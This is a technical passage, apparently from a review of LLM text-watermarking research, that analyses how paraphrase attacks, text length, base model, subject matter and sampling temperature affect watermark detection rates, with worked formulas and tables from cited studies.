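At the heaviest of these settings, the automatic check rejected 3% of rewrites, but human raters reported significant differences in 30% of their ratings. The human sample is small, and the raters agreed exactly on only 28% of the pairs, though in another 60% their scores differed by one point. Even so, the gap between the check and the raters widens steadily as DIPPER changes more words. The raters noticed that DIPPER replaced newly coined names, such as those of special moves in a game, and sometimes left out important content. The automatic check can miss such errors because it averages over the whole passage, so changing one name or one "not" barely affects the score.

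BERTScore is another common choice. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using a language model's internal representations, and combines the similarities. Unrelated texts in the same language often score well above zero, so a BERTScore on its own is hard to interpret. Evaluators can get a baseline by scoring each rewrite against an original it did not come from, then measure how far rewrites paired with their own originals score above it.

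Scores such as BLEU and word error rate measure overlap in wording rather than meaning. Liang and colleagues found that most attacks preserve meaning, as measured by BERTScore and P-SP, but score lower on wording overlap, as a good paraphrase should. Low overlap is evidence that the attacker reworded the text, but not that the paraphrase is accurate.

A language model can also act as judge, and it costs much less than three editors. It can catch a reversed claim or a missing condition that an average of word representations would miss, but it has to compare the rewrite with the original. Huo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a blind judge of text quality, comparing each scheme's watermarked text with unwatermarked text. Those comparisons measure how adding the watermark affected quality. They don't measure how much meaning was lost when the same model was prompted to rewrite the text in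 new wording, the prompt that hurt the token-level schemes most.

Using a different model to judge the paraphrases is safer, because a model that misreads a sentence while rewriting it may misread it again while judging. Having people rate a sample, as Krishna and colleagues did, also helps show whether the judge's standard resembles that of human raters.

Length needs a separate check, because a rewrite may be a summary, stop halfway, or include an introduction added by the chat model. The ratio of the rewrite's length to the original's catches many of these failures. Length also affects detection. If a rewrite is 60% as long as the original, KGW's expected z-score falls by about 23% even if the watermark signal per token is unchanged. Krishna and colleagues removed this effect by cutting the original, the rewrite and the human text to the same number of words before running the detectors.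 Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep the length similar, which works only if ChatGPT follows the instruction.

Repeated rewriting makes all these checks more important, because small errors accumulate. Krishna and colleagues warn that passing a text through DIPPER repeatedly changes its meaning too much. An evaluator should compare the final version with the original text, because the two may be far apart even if each round is faithful to the one before.

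### Counting the rewrites that fail

Some rewrites will fail the meaning check, and the evaluator has to decide what to do with them. Suppose a paraphraser rewrites 100 watermarked texts, and the detector catches 40 of the rewrites and misses 60. Twenty rewrites have lost the original meaning, and the detector missed 18 of those, since the most thorough rewriting tends to destroy both the watermark and the meaning.

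| Treatment of failed rewrites | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 40 of 100 detected | 40% |
| Discard them | 38 of 80 detected | 47.5% |
| Count each one as a failed attack | 58 of 100 detected or useless | 58% |

All three figures come from the same experiment, and each can be reasonable. Keeping the failures shows how the paraphraser affects detection. Discarding them gives the detection rate for rewrites that someone might use. Counting them as failed attacks shows how often the attacker ends up without a usable, undetected text, though a real attacker might well try again. A paper that gives only "the true-positive rate after paraphrase" could be reporting any of the three.

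When a paper reports the overall rate and the share of rewrites that passed, readers can calculate limits on the effect of discarding. Let d be the share of all rewrites that the detector caught and q the share that passed the meaning check. Among the rewrites that passed, the true-positive rate must be between

(d − (1 − q)) / q and d / q

with 0% and 100% as the outer limits. The lower figure applies if the detector caught every failed rewrite and the upper one if it caught none.

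For KGW on GPT-2 XL text at 60/0, Krishna and colleagues' figures are d = 68.9% and q = 96.9%, so discarding the rewrites that failed P-SP would barely change the rate, which would lie between 67.9% and 71.1%. If only 70% of rewrites passed, as the human ratings suggest for this setting, the rate could lie anywhere from 55.6% to 98.4%. The 70% is a share of ratings from a small sample, so this range is only a rough illustration, but it shows that a lenient meaning check can make the treatment of failures look unimportant when it isn't.

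Discarding failed rewrites also complicates comparisons between schemes. If the paraphraser fails on different texts for each scheme, the test sets will differ, and a scheme that loses its difficult texts will look better. Evaluators can compare only the prompts for which every scheme's rewrite passed, but that favours easy prompts. It is simpler to publish four counts for each scheme: watermarks detected and missed among the rewrites that passed, and the same two among those that failed. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they need.

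## How text length changes the result

A true-positive rate measured after paraphrase applies only to texts of a particular length. Paraphrase reduces the watermark evidence in each token, but a longer text can make up for the loss. For KGW, the z-score formula gives the extra length needed.

### How many tokens a detector needs

Suppose green tokens are still a factor 1 + ε more common than chance after paraphrase, so that a text of T tokens contains γT(1 + ε) of them. Putting this count into the z-score formula gives the expected score:

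z = ε √(γT / (1 − γ))

Solving for T gives the length at which the expected score reaches a threshold z, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues set out in their reliability study:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ = 0.25, this simplifies to T = 3z²/ε². If ε is 0.5, 37.5% of the tokens are green instead of 25%, and the expected score reaches 4 after 192 tokens. If ε is 0.2, 30% of the tokens are green, and the score needs 1,200 tokens to reach 4. At a threshold of 2.33, which allows a false-positive rate of 1%, text with ε = 0.2 needs about 400 tokens.

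The formula squares both ε and the threshold, so lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 3 in 100,000 roughly triples the required length.

At length T, the average score equals the threshold, so the detector misses about half the watermarked texts. To catch 90% of them, the average score must be well above the threshold, which requires considerably longer texts.

| Green tokens after paraphrase | Threshold | Tokens to catch half | Tokens to catch 90% |
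|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (ε = 0.5) | 2.33 | 65 | 170 |
| 37.5% (ε = 0.5) | 4 | 192 | 350 |
| 30% (ε = 0.2) | 2.33 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 30% (ε = 0.2) | 4 | 1,200 | 2,150 |

The table assumes that every text keeps the same ε. Real paraphrasers copy more from some texts than from others, so the detector flags some texts after relatively few tokens and others only after very many.

The formula also assumes an unbiased key. If a key makes 25.5% of ordinary tokens green instead of 25%, unwatermarked text has an ε of 0.02. A detector with a theoretical threshold can't distinguish a watermark that weak from the key's bias, however long the text is.

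### One scheme at four lengths

In *BiMark*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured detection at four text lengths. They used Llama-3-8B to continue news articles and paraphrased the output with DIPPER. Their own scheme, BiMark, divides the vocabulary in half ten times. Each time, a keyed coin flip decides which half becomes more likely, so the probabilities stay the same on average. The table shows true-positive rates without paraphrase and at their strongest DIPPER setting, 20/20.

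| Tokens | KGW, no paraphrase | KGW after DIPPER | SynthID-Text after DIPPER | BiMark after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.9% | 13.1% | 50.0% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 27.4% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| 200 | 98.1% | 49.4% | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 66.5% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

The table does not state a false-positive rate, but Feng and colleagues used 1% in their main detection experiment, and the KGW figures fit that rate. At the 1% threshold of 2.33, catching 49.4% of 200-token texts implies an average score of about 2.3. If that average grows with the square root of the length and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the true-positive rate should be 12% at 50 tokens, 24% at 100 and 69% at 300. The reported rates are within 3 percentage points of these. A stricter false-positive rate would also fit if scores varied more between texts, so the match supports 1% but doesn't prove it.

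At 50 tokens, the detector caught 68.9% of the unparaphrased KGW texts. By the same calculation, this implies that they carried about two and a half times as much signal as paraphrased texts of the same length, so paraphrased text has to be about six times as long to be detected at the same rate. The detector would need about 500 tokens to catch 90% of the paraphrased texts, even though the paraphrase was mild.

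Length can also change which scheme looks best. After DIPPER paraphrasing, BiMark leads SynthID-Text by 10 points at 50 tokens, trails it by 5 at 100 and 7 at 200, and is 1 point ahead at 300. KGW's position is harder to judge because Feng and colleagues don't give its bias δ for this test, and a larger δ would have raised its scores at every length.

### The 2023 reliability study

The idea of treating detection as a function of length comes largely from Kirchenbauer and colleagues. In 2023, they measured how much text a detector needs after paraphrase. They had the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model continue web text from C4, with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and green lists set by the previous token, then rewrote the texts with GPT-3.5 and with DIPPER at 40/40. Most of their measurements used more than 500 watermarked texts and more than 500 human-written ones.

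Before paraphrase, the AUC was above 0.999 at the lengths in the study's main comparison. With either paraphraser, it stayed above 0.85 at about 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The models are old, and readers can infer little about detection at a strict threshold even from an AUC of 0.9. The appendix also plots the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% against length, which is more useful to someone who has to avoid false accusations.

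The paraphrasers also shortened the texts. DIPPER cut texts of about 600 tokens to about 500, and GPT-3.5, which tended to summarise long inputs, cut them to about 300. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 1,000 tokens, it still returned only about 300. None of the prompts they tried for keeping the original length solved the problem.

When a paraphrase shortens a text from 600 tokens to 300, the lost length alone lowers KGW's expected z-score by 29%. Shortening it from 1,000 tokens to 300 lowers the score by 45%. A detection rate reported for 1,000-token texts could therefore come from a test on 300 tokens, so evaluators need to report the length both before and after paraphrase.

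Shortening also makes the published curves less certain at long lengths. To plot AUC against length, Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the detector on increasingly long openings of each text. Only a few paraphrases reached 600 tokens, so the curves are faded there. Paraphrases that kept the full length of the original may also have kept more of its wording, so the AUC at 600 tokens may be too high for typical paraphrases.

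Extra length only helps if the extra text carries the watermark. If someone puts 150 watermarked tokens into a human-written document to make 600 in total, the expected number of excess green tokens stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, so the expected z-score halves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the WinMax detector for such cases. It searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score. Because it tries many stretches, it also finds higher scores in unwatermarked text, so its threshold needs to be set on such text.

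### Fourteen human writers

The same study includes one of the few tests with human paraphrasers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers to Reddit questions, removing the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The students could not use AI writing tools, and the three whose rewrites had the lowest watermark detection scores each won a $100 gift card. The rewrites stayed close to the originals, as measured by P-SP, the similarity score that Krishna and colleagues also used.

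On average, the detector reached a z-score of 4 after about 800 tokens, but this length varied widely between writers. The detector caught two of them after about 250 tokens, but one strong paraphraser did not submit enough text to be caught.

The 800 tokens came from several texts, because Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined all the passages that each student rewrote and measured the score as the combined text grew. The original answers were supposed to be 200 to 300 words long, so 800 tokens is two to four answers. If the signal was spread evenly, a single 300-token rewrite would score about 2.4 on average. Slightly more than half of such rewrites would pass a threshold of 2.33, but only about 6% would pass a threshold of 4. The result is therefore much more encouraging for a teacher with a term's worth of essays from one student than for a teacher with one short answer.

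The test conditions also favoured detection. The texts came from Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, with δ = 4 instead of the usual 2, and the researchers kept only answers that scored above 9 before the rewriting. They reasonably wanted enough watermark for the students to remove, but a developer might not choose such a strong setting. In a separate comparison at δ = 4, human raters preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 cases. Detecting a weaker watermark after rewriting would probably take more than 800 tokens.

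The study's abstract gives the false-positive rate as 1 in 100,000, but a z-score of 4 corresponds to about 3 in 100,000, the figure given in the appendix. A rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a z-score of about 4.26, which would take roughly 900 tokens.

### Short texts and repeated rewriting

Short texts contain less evidence of a watermark, and they can also need a higher detection threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the z-score threshold that kept the false-positive rate at 0.1% for texts of different lengths. In theory it is 3.09 at every length, but for the shortest texts it was closer to 4 because the normal approximation is poor at those lengths. For longer texts it settled near 3.09, but only when the detector counted each repeated token sequence once.

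At a given ε, raising the threshold from 3.09 to 4 increases the required text length by about two thirds. Evaluators should use negatives of the same length as the paraphrased texts. A threshold set on 600-token negatives would probably be too low for 100-token paraphrases, which would increase false positives along with detections.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, tested repeated paraphrase on short texts. They used KGW to watermark news continuations of about 300 tokens from two models in Meta's OPT family. For OPT-13B, one pass through DIPPER reduced the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one pass through the chat model LLaMA-2-7B reduced it to 54.6%. After five passes, the rate was below 20%. For texts of 50 or 100 tokens, detection after repeated paraphrase was about as good as guessing.

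The formula gives a rough idea of how much text would make up for this. If the detector catches 20% of 300-token texts at a threshold of 2.33, their average score is about 1.5. Catching half of them would take about 740 tokens, and catching 90% would take about 1,750. Many essays are that long, but a typical email or forum post is much shorter.

In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text*, Mansouri, Marvania and Safikhani (2026) tested green-list watermarks on passages of 300 to 1,500 tokens after up to eight rounds of paraphrase. Their detector is a trained classifier that uses the green tokens in a sliding window and the change in local scores when the text is paraphrased again. It reached an AUC of 0.912 at 1,500 tokens after eight rounds, and they report gains of 0.10 to 0.15 or more over earlier detectors. But AUC does not give the detection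 rate at a fixed false-positive rate, and a trained classifier has no theoretical false-positive rate.

### Counting the tokens to detection

Some researchers report a length instead of a detection rate. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Mark My Words*, measure a watermark's "size", the number of tokens needed to detect it at a false-positive rate of 2%. Their benchmark has 296 prompts for book reports, short stories and fake news articles, with outputs of up to 1,024 tokens. For each output, they find the length of the shortest opening passage that the detector flags. The size is the median of these lengths, counting the length as infinite if the detector never flags the output.

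To compare schemes at similar text quality, Piet and colleagues tested more than 1,200 combinations of schemes and settings and looked for the smallest watermark size, meaning the number of tokens needed for detection, with at most a 1% loss in quality. On text from Llama 2 7B-chat, KGW needed 50 to 60 tokens at the low and medium levels of randomness that they consider most common. A size of 55 tokens is easier to interpret than an AUC of 0.999, and size can still distinguish schemes that all detect long, unaltered texts almost perfectly.

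Size is an optimistic estimate of the length a user needs. The detector tests each output repeatedly as the text grows, and size counts only the tokens up to the first success. A text flagged at 55 tokens might fall below the threshold again at 60. A detector that stopped at the first success would need a stricter threshold than one that tested each text once to keep the same false positive rate, as with a search over many keys. Size is also a median, so it doesn't show how long the harder half of the texts would have to be.

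Watermark size cannot distinguish between strong paraphrasers. If the detector misses more than half of the outputs, the median is infinite, so a paraphraser that removes 55% of watermarks and one that removes all of them give the same size. Piet and colleagues therefore used the detection rate for attacked texts. In their detailed results, GPT-3.5 removed the watermark at least 60% of the time, though their introduction gives 50% for the best scheme. They also left paraphrase out of their overall score for tamper resistance, partly because strong paraphrasing models can be expensive and may add watermarks of their own. A small size and a good tamper-resistance score are therefore weak evidence that a watermark survives paraphrase.

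*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023) uses the same benchmark and the same 2% limit on false positives but reports the average number of tokens instead of the median. An average needs a rule for texts that the detector never flags, because a single one would make it infinite. The paper's scheme needs fewer tokens than most of the other schemes, but only its detector can use the language model's probabilities. The comparison does not cover robustness to editing.

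For paraphrased text, a table of true-positive rates at several lengths is more informative than a single token count. The table is still meaningful when most texts escape detection, and readers can pick the length that matches their use.

### Whether enough text always allows detection

Sadasivan and colleagues also argue mathematically that reliable detection of AI text may become impossible. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

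A detector in effect picks out a set of texts to flag, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Applying this limit along the whole ROC curve gives a bound on the area:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above about 0.6. A detector can catch 90% of machine text at a false-positive rate of 1% only if the distance is at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the distance will shrink as language models get better at imitating human writing. As partial evidence, they estimate that larger versions of GPT-2 produce text closer to web text than smaller versions do.

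Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that the distance grows as the detector sees more text. For n independent samples from the same source, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two sources are identical. If the distance for one sample is d, the number of samples needed for an AUC of A grows in proportion to

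(1/d²) × ln(1 / (1 − A))

With d = 0.1 and A = 0.9, this is about 230, up to a constant factor. As in the token formula, halving the signal quadruples the text required. In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two independent texts from the same source instead of one.

A sample here means a sentence or a whole text, and the simplest version of the proof assumes that samples are independent. The paper's example is a social media account with many posts. A school essay might have 30 sentences, all on one topic and each depending on the last. A second theorem allows for dependence but requires more samples. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) restates the limit and adds that longer text may contain more evidence, but that the formula alone does not guarantee that the error approaches zero. For example, if one person in ten wrote exactly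 as the model does, those people's texts would be indistinguishable from the model's at any length.

The bound barely limits detection of unaltered watermarked text. The watermark deliberately moves the model's output away from human writing, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that the bound can then be close to 1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that a large difference helps only if the detector can find it. The secret key gives a watermark detector a simple rule for doing so, which other detectors lack.

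Detection after paraphrase depends on how much the rewritten watermarked text still differs statistically from text without a watermark. An ideal paraphraser would choose at random among all texts with the same meaning, regardless of the original wording, so it would leave no trace of a watermark like KGW's and extra text would not help. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such a paraphraser, and that GPT-3.5 left detectable traces even when rewriting text from the much weaker LLaMA-7B. A watermark carried by the meaning of sentences could in principle survive even an ideal paraphraser.

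The two theorems are compatible. The bound limits what a detector can do with a given amount of text, and the reply shows that a steady remaining signal can be detected with enough text. Neither gives the size of the signal after a real paraphrase, so settling the dispute over watermarks requires measuring ε and comparing the length needed for detection with the length of the texts people want to check.

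Longer texts can bring detection close to 100% only if some of the watermark survives in every text. If a paraphraser completely removed the watermark from 30% of texts, the true-positive rate could never exceed about 70% at a false-positive rate of 1%, even for texts as long as a book. Measurements at increasing lengths would reveal this if the rate levelled off below 100%. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, KGW's rate was still rising at 300 tokens, the longest texts they paraphrased, so their data can't show whether such a ceiling exists.

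## How the base model and the subject matter change the result

How much text a detector needs depends on ε, the excess of green tokens left after paraphrase. That excess depends partly on how large it was before paraphrase, which varies with the base model and the kind of text it writes.

### Why predictable text carries a weak watermark

Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 0.99 at one point in a text and 0.5 at another, and both times spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. KGW with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 multiplies the probability of each green token by about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The most likely token is green for one key in four.

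| | Favourite token at 0.99 | Favourite token at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its probability if it is green | 0.996 | 0.740 |
| Its probability if it is red | 0.974 | 0.278 |
| Average chance that the next token is green | 26.3% | 61.6% |
| Tokens needed for an expected z of 4 | about 17,000 | about 22 |

When the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, the model writes it almost regardless of the key, so the token is green barely more often than chance. Real texts mix these predictable positions with free ones. If half the positions are predictable, the expected z reaches 4 after about 83 tokens, nearly four times as many as when every position is free, because the predictable half adds noise to the green count but almost no signal.

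The exponential scheme has the same weakness. A watermarked token with probability 0.99 adds about 1.007 to the detector's sum on average, barely more than the average of 1 for an unwatermarked token.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes the limit in terms of coin tosses. If a model can write only two tokens, a 50/50 choice between them is a fair coin toss, and a scheme can replace the toss with a keyed bit. A 99/1 choice is equivalent to tossing a fair coin 2% of the time and writing the likelier token the other 98%. A scheme that preserves the model's probabilities can therefore use only 2% of such positions. The 50/50 choice has 1 bit of entropy, and the 99/1 choice has about 0.08 bits.

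Some kinds of writing contain many lopsided choices. After "import numpy as" in a Python program, the next token is almost always "np". *WaterMod* (2025) compares average token entropy across tasks and finds it lower for mathematical reasoning and for code than for continuing C4 web text. One of its two measures is spike entropy, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced with KGW:

S = Σ_i p_i / (1 + η p_i)

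*WaterMod* sets η = 1, so S is 0.5 when the next token is certain and close to 1 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The two positions in the table have S values of about 0.51 and 0.83.

Paraphrasing probably makes the problem worse. The names and stock phrases that paraphrasers leave unchanged are often the words to which the base model gave the highest probability. The surviving text may therefore carry less watermark signal per token than the rewritten text did, so the share of tokens that survive can overstate the share of the signal that survives.

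### Three base models in WaterPark

Liang and colleagues built WaterPark, a platform that combines ten watermark schemes with twelve attacks, and ran their tests on it. The attacks include lowercasing, typos, DIPPER, back-translation and mixing watermarked text with human writing. They used three base models: OPT-1.3B, a LLaMA-3 chat model that they list as having 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their five datasets cover web text (C4), general questions and answers (HC3), legal questions and answers, story completion and the conclusions of research papers. They fixed the false-positive rate at 1% in all tests.

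The table gives true-positive rates before and after DIPPER with a word change of 40, for the six schemes with results on all three models.

| Scheme | OPT-1.3B, C4 | LLaMA-3, C4 | Qwen2.5-14B, paper conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.2% → 85.8% | 89.6% → 33.4% | 99.3% → 48.5% |
| Unigram | 96.4% → 91.6% | 81.4% → 63.3% | 99.3% → 87.7% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 99.6% → 96.2% | 79.0% → 30.3% | 99.9% → 73.8% |
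| Exponential scheme | 99.8% → 84.7% | 99.6% → 62.3% | 99.6% → 56.0% |
| SIR | 95.4% → 81.4% | 56.6% → 8.1% | 97.8% → 30.0% |
| UPV | 77.6% → 5.7% | 58.8% → 35.5% | 40.0% → 8.0% |

Changing the model from OPT to LLaMA-3 lowered KGW's score more than paraphrasing with DIPPER did on OPT. DIPPER lowered the score on OPT texts by 13 points, and paraphrased LLaMA-3 texts scored 52 points lower than paraphrased OPT texts.

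The Qwen column uses a different dataset as well as a different model. KGW's rate after DIPPER is 15 points higher on Qwen than on LLaMA-3, but the difference could come from the model, from the freedom a research summary allows, or from both. Only the OPT and LLaMA-3 columns use the same kind of text.

The figures reported by Liang and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that schemes rank consistently across models and datasets, and that robustness therefore depends mainly on a scheme's design. After paraphrasing with DIPPER, the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues ranks first of six on OPT, fifth on LLaMA-3 and second on Qwen. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.89 between OPT and Qwen, 0.43 between LLaMA-3 and Qwen, and 0.09 between OPT and LLaMA-3. The middle of the LLaMA-3 ranking is uncertain, since third and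 fifth place are only 5 points apart. But the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues trails Unigram by 33 points on that model, which is too much to attribute to chance.

The reversal is larger under back-translation, where the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues kept a detection rate of 15.4% on OPT and 1.0% on LLaMA-3 but 97.8% on Qwen, the highest of any scheme on that model. The description of the scheme as more vulnerable to translation than to DIPPER fits OPT and LLaMA-3 but does not match the main results, because those come from Qwen.

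Some individual figures are doubtful. On LLaMA-3, the detector for the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues caught 79.0% of untouched texts and 88.8% of texts with added typos, although typos should not make a watermark easier to find. A weaker version of the consistency claim does hold up, since on all three models Unigram ranks first or second after DIPPER paraphrasing and beats KGW. Liang and colleagues say in their guidelines for future research that robustness varies across models and datasets, and they recommend testing several combinations.

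### The perplexity explanation

Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on LLaMA-3 to its lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when predicting a text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. On the WikiText dataset, they measured a perplexity of about 12.4 for OPT and 6.2 for LLaMA-3. They reason that a small change to the probabilities has little effect when one token is already far more likely than the others. CTWL, a scheme that hides a message in the text, such as the date or the model's name, was an extreme case. In their tests, its detector worked well on OPT, did very badly on LLaMA-3 and failed completely on LLaMA-3's answers to HC3 questions.

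The explanation agrees with the arithmetic above but is incomplete. Perplexity on WikiText measures how well a model predicts human writing, but a watermark depends on how uncertain the model is while generating its own text. The Qwen result also fits the explanation poorly. On C4 text without paraphrase, KGW's rate was 99.2% on both Qwen2.5-14B and OPT-1.3B, although Qwen is a much larger and newer model. Either Qwen's output had more entropy than its size would suggest, or something else weakened the watermark on LLaMA-3, such as the chat format or the sampling settings.

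Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *The Feasibility of Topic-Based Watermarking on Academic Peer Reviews*, had Llama-3.1-8B write peer reviews from the titles and abstracts of machine-learning papers. They used the base model alone, the base model with two example reviews in the prompt (few-shot), and a version they fine-tuned on real reviews. For each, they generated 1,000 reviews of about 200 tokens, then paraphrased them with DIPPER at 60/40.

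| Scheme | Base model | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 97.1% → 75.4% | 97.5% → 74.8% | 92.6% → 65.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 90.9% → 17.3% | 95.9% → 22.5% | 96.0% → 15.9% |
| Topic-based scheme | 94.6% → 87.6% | 62.2% → 51.7% | 88.0% → 58.4% |

Each scheme used its own threshold, so rates can be compared between columns but not between rows. Without a watermark, 492 of the 1,000 base-model reviews had a perplexity above 20, measured by the model that wrote them. None of the few-shot reviews did. KGW's rates were nevertheless almost the same in both settings, so perplexity alone does not explain the results. Fine-tuning, which teaches the model the conventions of one kind of document, did lower KGW's rate by about 10 points after DIPPER. Nemecek and colleagues give a different cause for the topic-based scheme's drop in the few-shot setting. The example reviews were about other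 papers, so the topic the generator picked from the prompt often did not match the topic of the review.

### Questions, stories and summaries

To compare subject matter directly, Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write watermarked text for all five datasets. These rates are for unparaphrased text at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Scheme | Paper conclusions | C4 | Stories | HC3 questions | Legal questions |
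|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 86.4% | 89.1% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 93.4% |
| Exponential scheme | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| SIR | 97.8% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 56.6% | 63.1% |
| UPV | 40.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 43.0% |

SIR loses more than a third of its detections on the two question-answering sets, while the exponential scheme loses almost none. Liang and colleagues suggest that answers contain more technical terms and fixed expressions, which leave the model less choice of words, whereas the same findings can be summarized in many ways. Answers may also be shorter, which would lower detection in every scheme.

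A drop from 99% to 93% on clean text can become a much larger gap once paraphrasing removes part of the signal. In the normal model with σ = 1, DIPPER at a word change of 40 reduced KGW's average score on paper conclusions to about 48% of its original value. If it did the same to the HC3 answers, KGW's true-positive rate would be about 30%, compared with 48.5% on the conclusions. This is only an estimate, since DIPPER may change answers more or less than it changes conclusions.

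Switching the dataset from C4 to HC3 made little difference on OPT-1.3B but changed Unigram's ROC-AUC by 0.28 on LLaMA-3. A test that covers several subjects but only one old, high-entropy model therefore tends to underestimate the effect of subject matter.

Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared eight watermarking schemes in *EntroBench*, a benchmark of seven tasks at three levels of entropy, after searching for suitable settings for each scheme. They found that the schemes performed inconsistently across the three levels, and that the trade-off between detection and output quality changed with the task. They also found that ordinary uses of a model's output, with no intention of hiding its origin, could weaken the watermark substantially. An evaluation limited to deliberate paraphrase would miss that loss.

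### Sampling temperature

Developers and users can also change entropy directly, through the sampling temperature. The program divides each logit by the temperature T before applying softmax.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature T = 1. The likelier token's probability rises to 0.96 at T = 0.7 and to 0.999 at T = 0.3, and falls to 0.83 at T = 1.4. Lowering the temperature makes uncertain positions nearly certain, which leaves the watermark little room to influence the choice of token.

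Liang and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 on OPT-1.3B increased KGW's true-positive rate by only about 5 points. Rates on that model were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement. They left out the exponential scheme and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues because, they argued, neither produces an explicit altered distribution. But temperature matters to both schemes too, since it shapes the probabilities from which they choose tokens.

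Fernandez and colleagues showed how much sampling temperature affects detection, even without a paraphrase attack. They studied post-hoc watermarking, in which a model rewrites an existing text and adds the watermark as it writes. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs with the exponential scheme and kept outputs of 400 to 600 tokens. For English, the median p-value was about 0.015 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.00015 at 1.0 and 7 in a billion at 1.2. With a threshold of 1%, the detector would therefore miss more than half of the texts written at 0.8, while at 1.0 it would catch more than half even with a threshold of 0.1%.

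The language of the text also affects the result. At a temperature of 0.8, the median p-value for French was about 0.15, ten times as high as for English. At 1.2, the French, Spanish and Russian texts all had far stronger watermarks than the English ones but lost more of the original meaning. The similarity score for Russian fell from 0.908 to 0.836 between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the English score fell only from 0.960 to 0.946.

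A detection result on one model may not hold on another, and nobody has pinned down why. In *Temperature Matters*, Youbi Idrissi, Millunzi and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the detection results of Aaronson's scheme on Vicuna-7B. With prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and a false-positive rate of 2%, the detector caught only 15% of watermarked answers, before any attack. Short answers from the chat model or a mistake in the reimplementation could partly explain the low rate. It is hard to attribute it to the model alone, because the exponential scheme reached 99.6% on LLaMA-3 in WaterPark.

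Their own scheme uses the key to vary the temperature from token to token, and it reached 90% in the same test. But its detector scores a text by the probability the model assigns it, and the negatives were human answers. A language model usually gives its own unwatermarked writing higher probabilities than human writing, so some of the 90% may come from detecting machine text in general. Using unwatermarked Vicuna answers as negatives would have shown whether it did.

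### Code

Code leaves a model even less freedom than a factual answer does, because it has to run. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models of four sizes rewrite 1,138 short Python functions with the exponential scheme, then ran each function's unit tests. The table gives the share of functions that still passed, and the share of the passing functions that the detector caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

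| Model | Passed tests, T = 1.0 | Detected, T = 1.0 | Passed tests, T = 1.4 | Detected, T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The 70B model kept its programs working at every temperature but never left a detectable watermark. Its median p-value was about 0.4, close to the 0.5 expected from unwatermarked code. The 8B model left a detectable watermark in some programs at T = 1.4 but broke 29% of them. It is important to count only working programs because broken code often contains repeated text, which inflates detection. When Fernandez and colleagues counted every program, the 1B model's detection rate at T = 1.4 was 72%.

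The functions were short, averaging 180 tokens in one collection and 80 in the other, so low rates are unsurprising. But length can't explain the gap between the 8B and 70B models, since both rewrote the same functions. Fernandez and colleagues attribute it to the lower entropy of larger models. They saw a similar pattern in passages from Dickens, where only small models reached very strong watermarks. Size was not the only factor, since Google's Gemma-3 models had such low entropy that even the smallest was nearly absent from the high-detection results.

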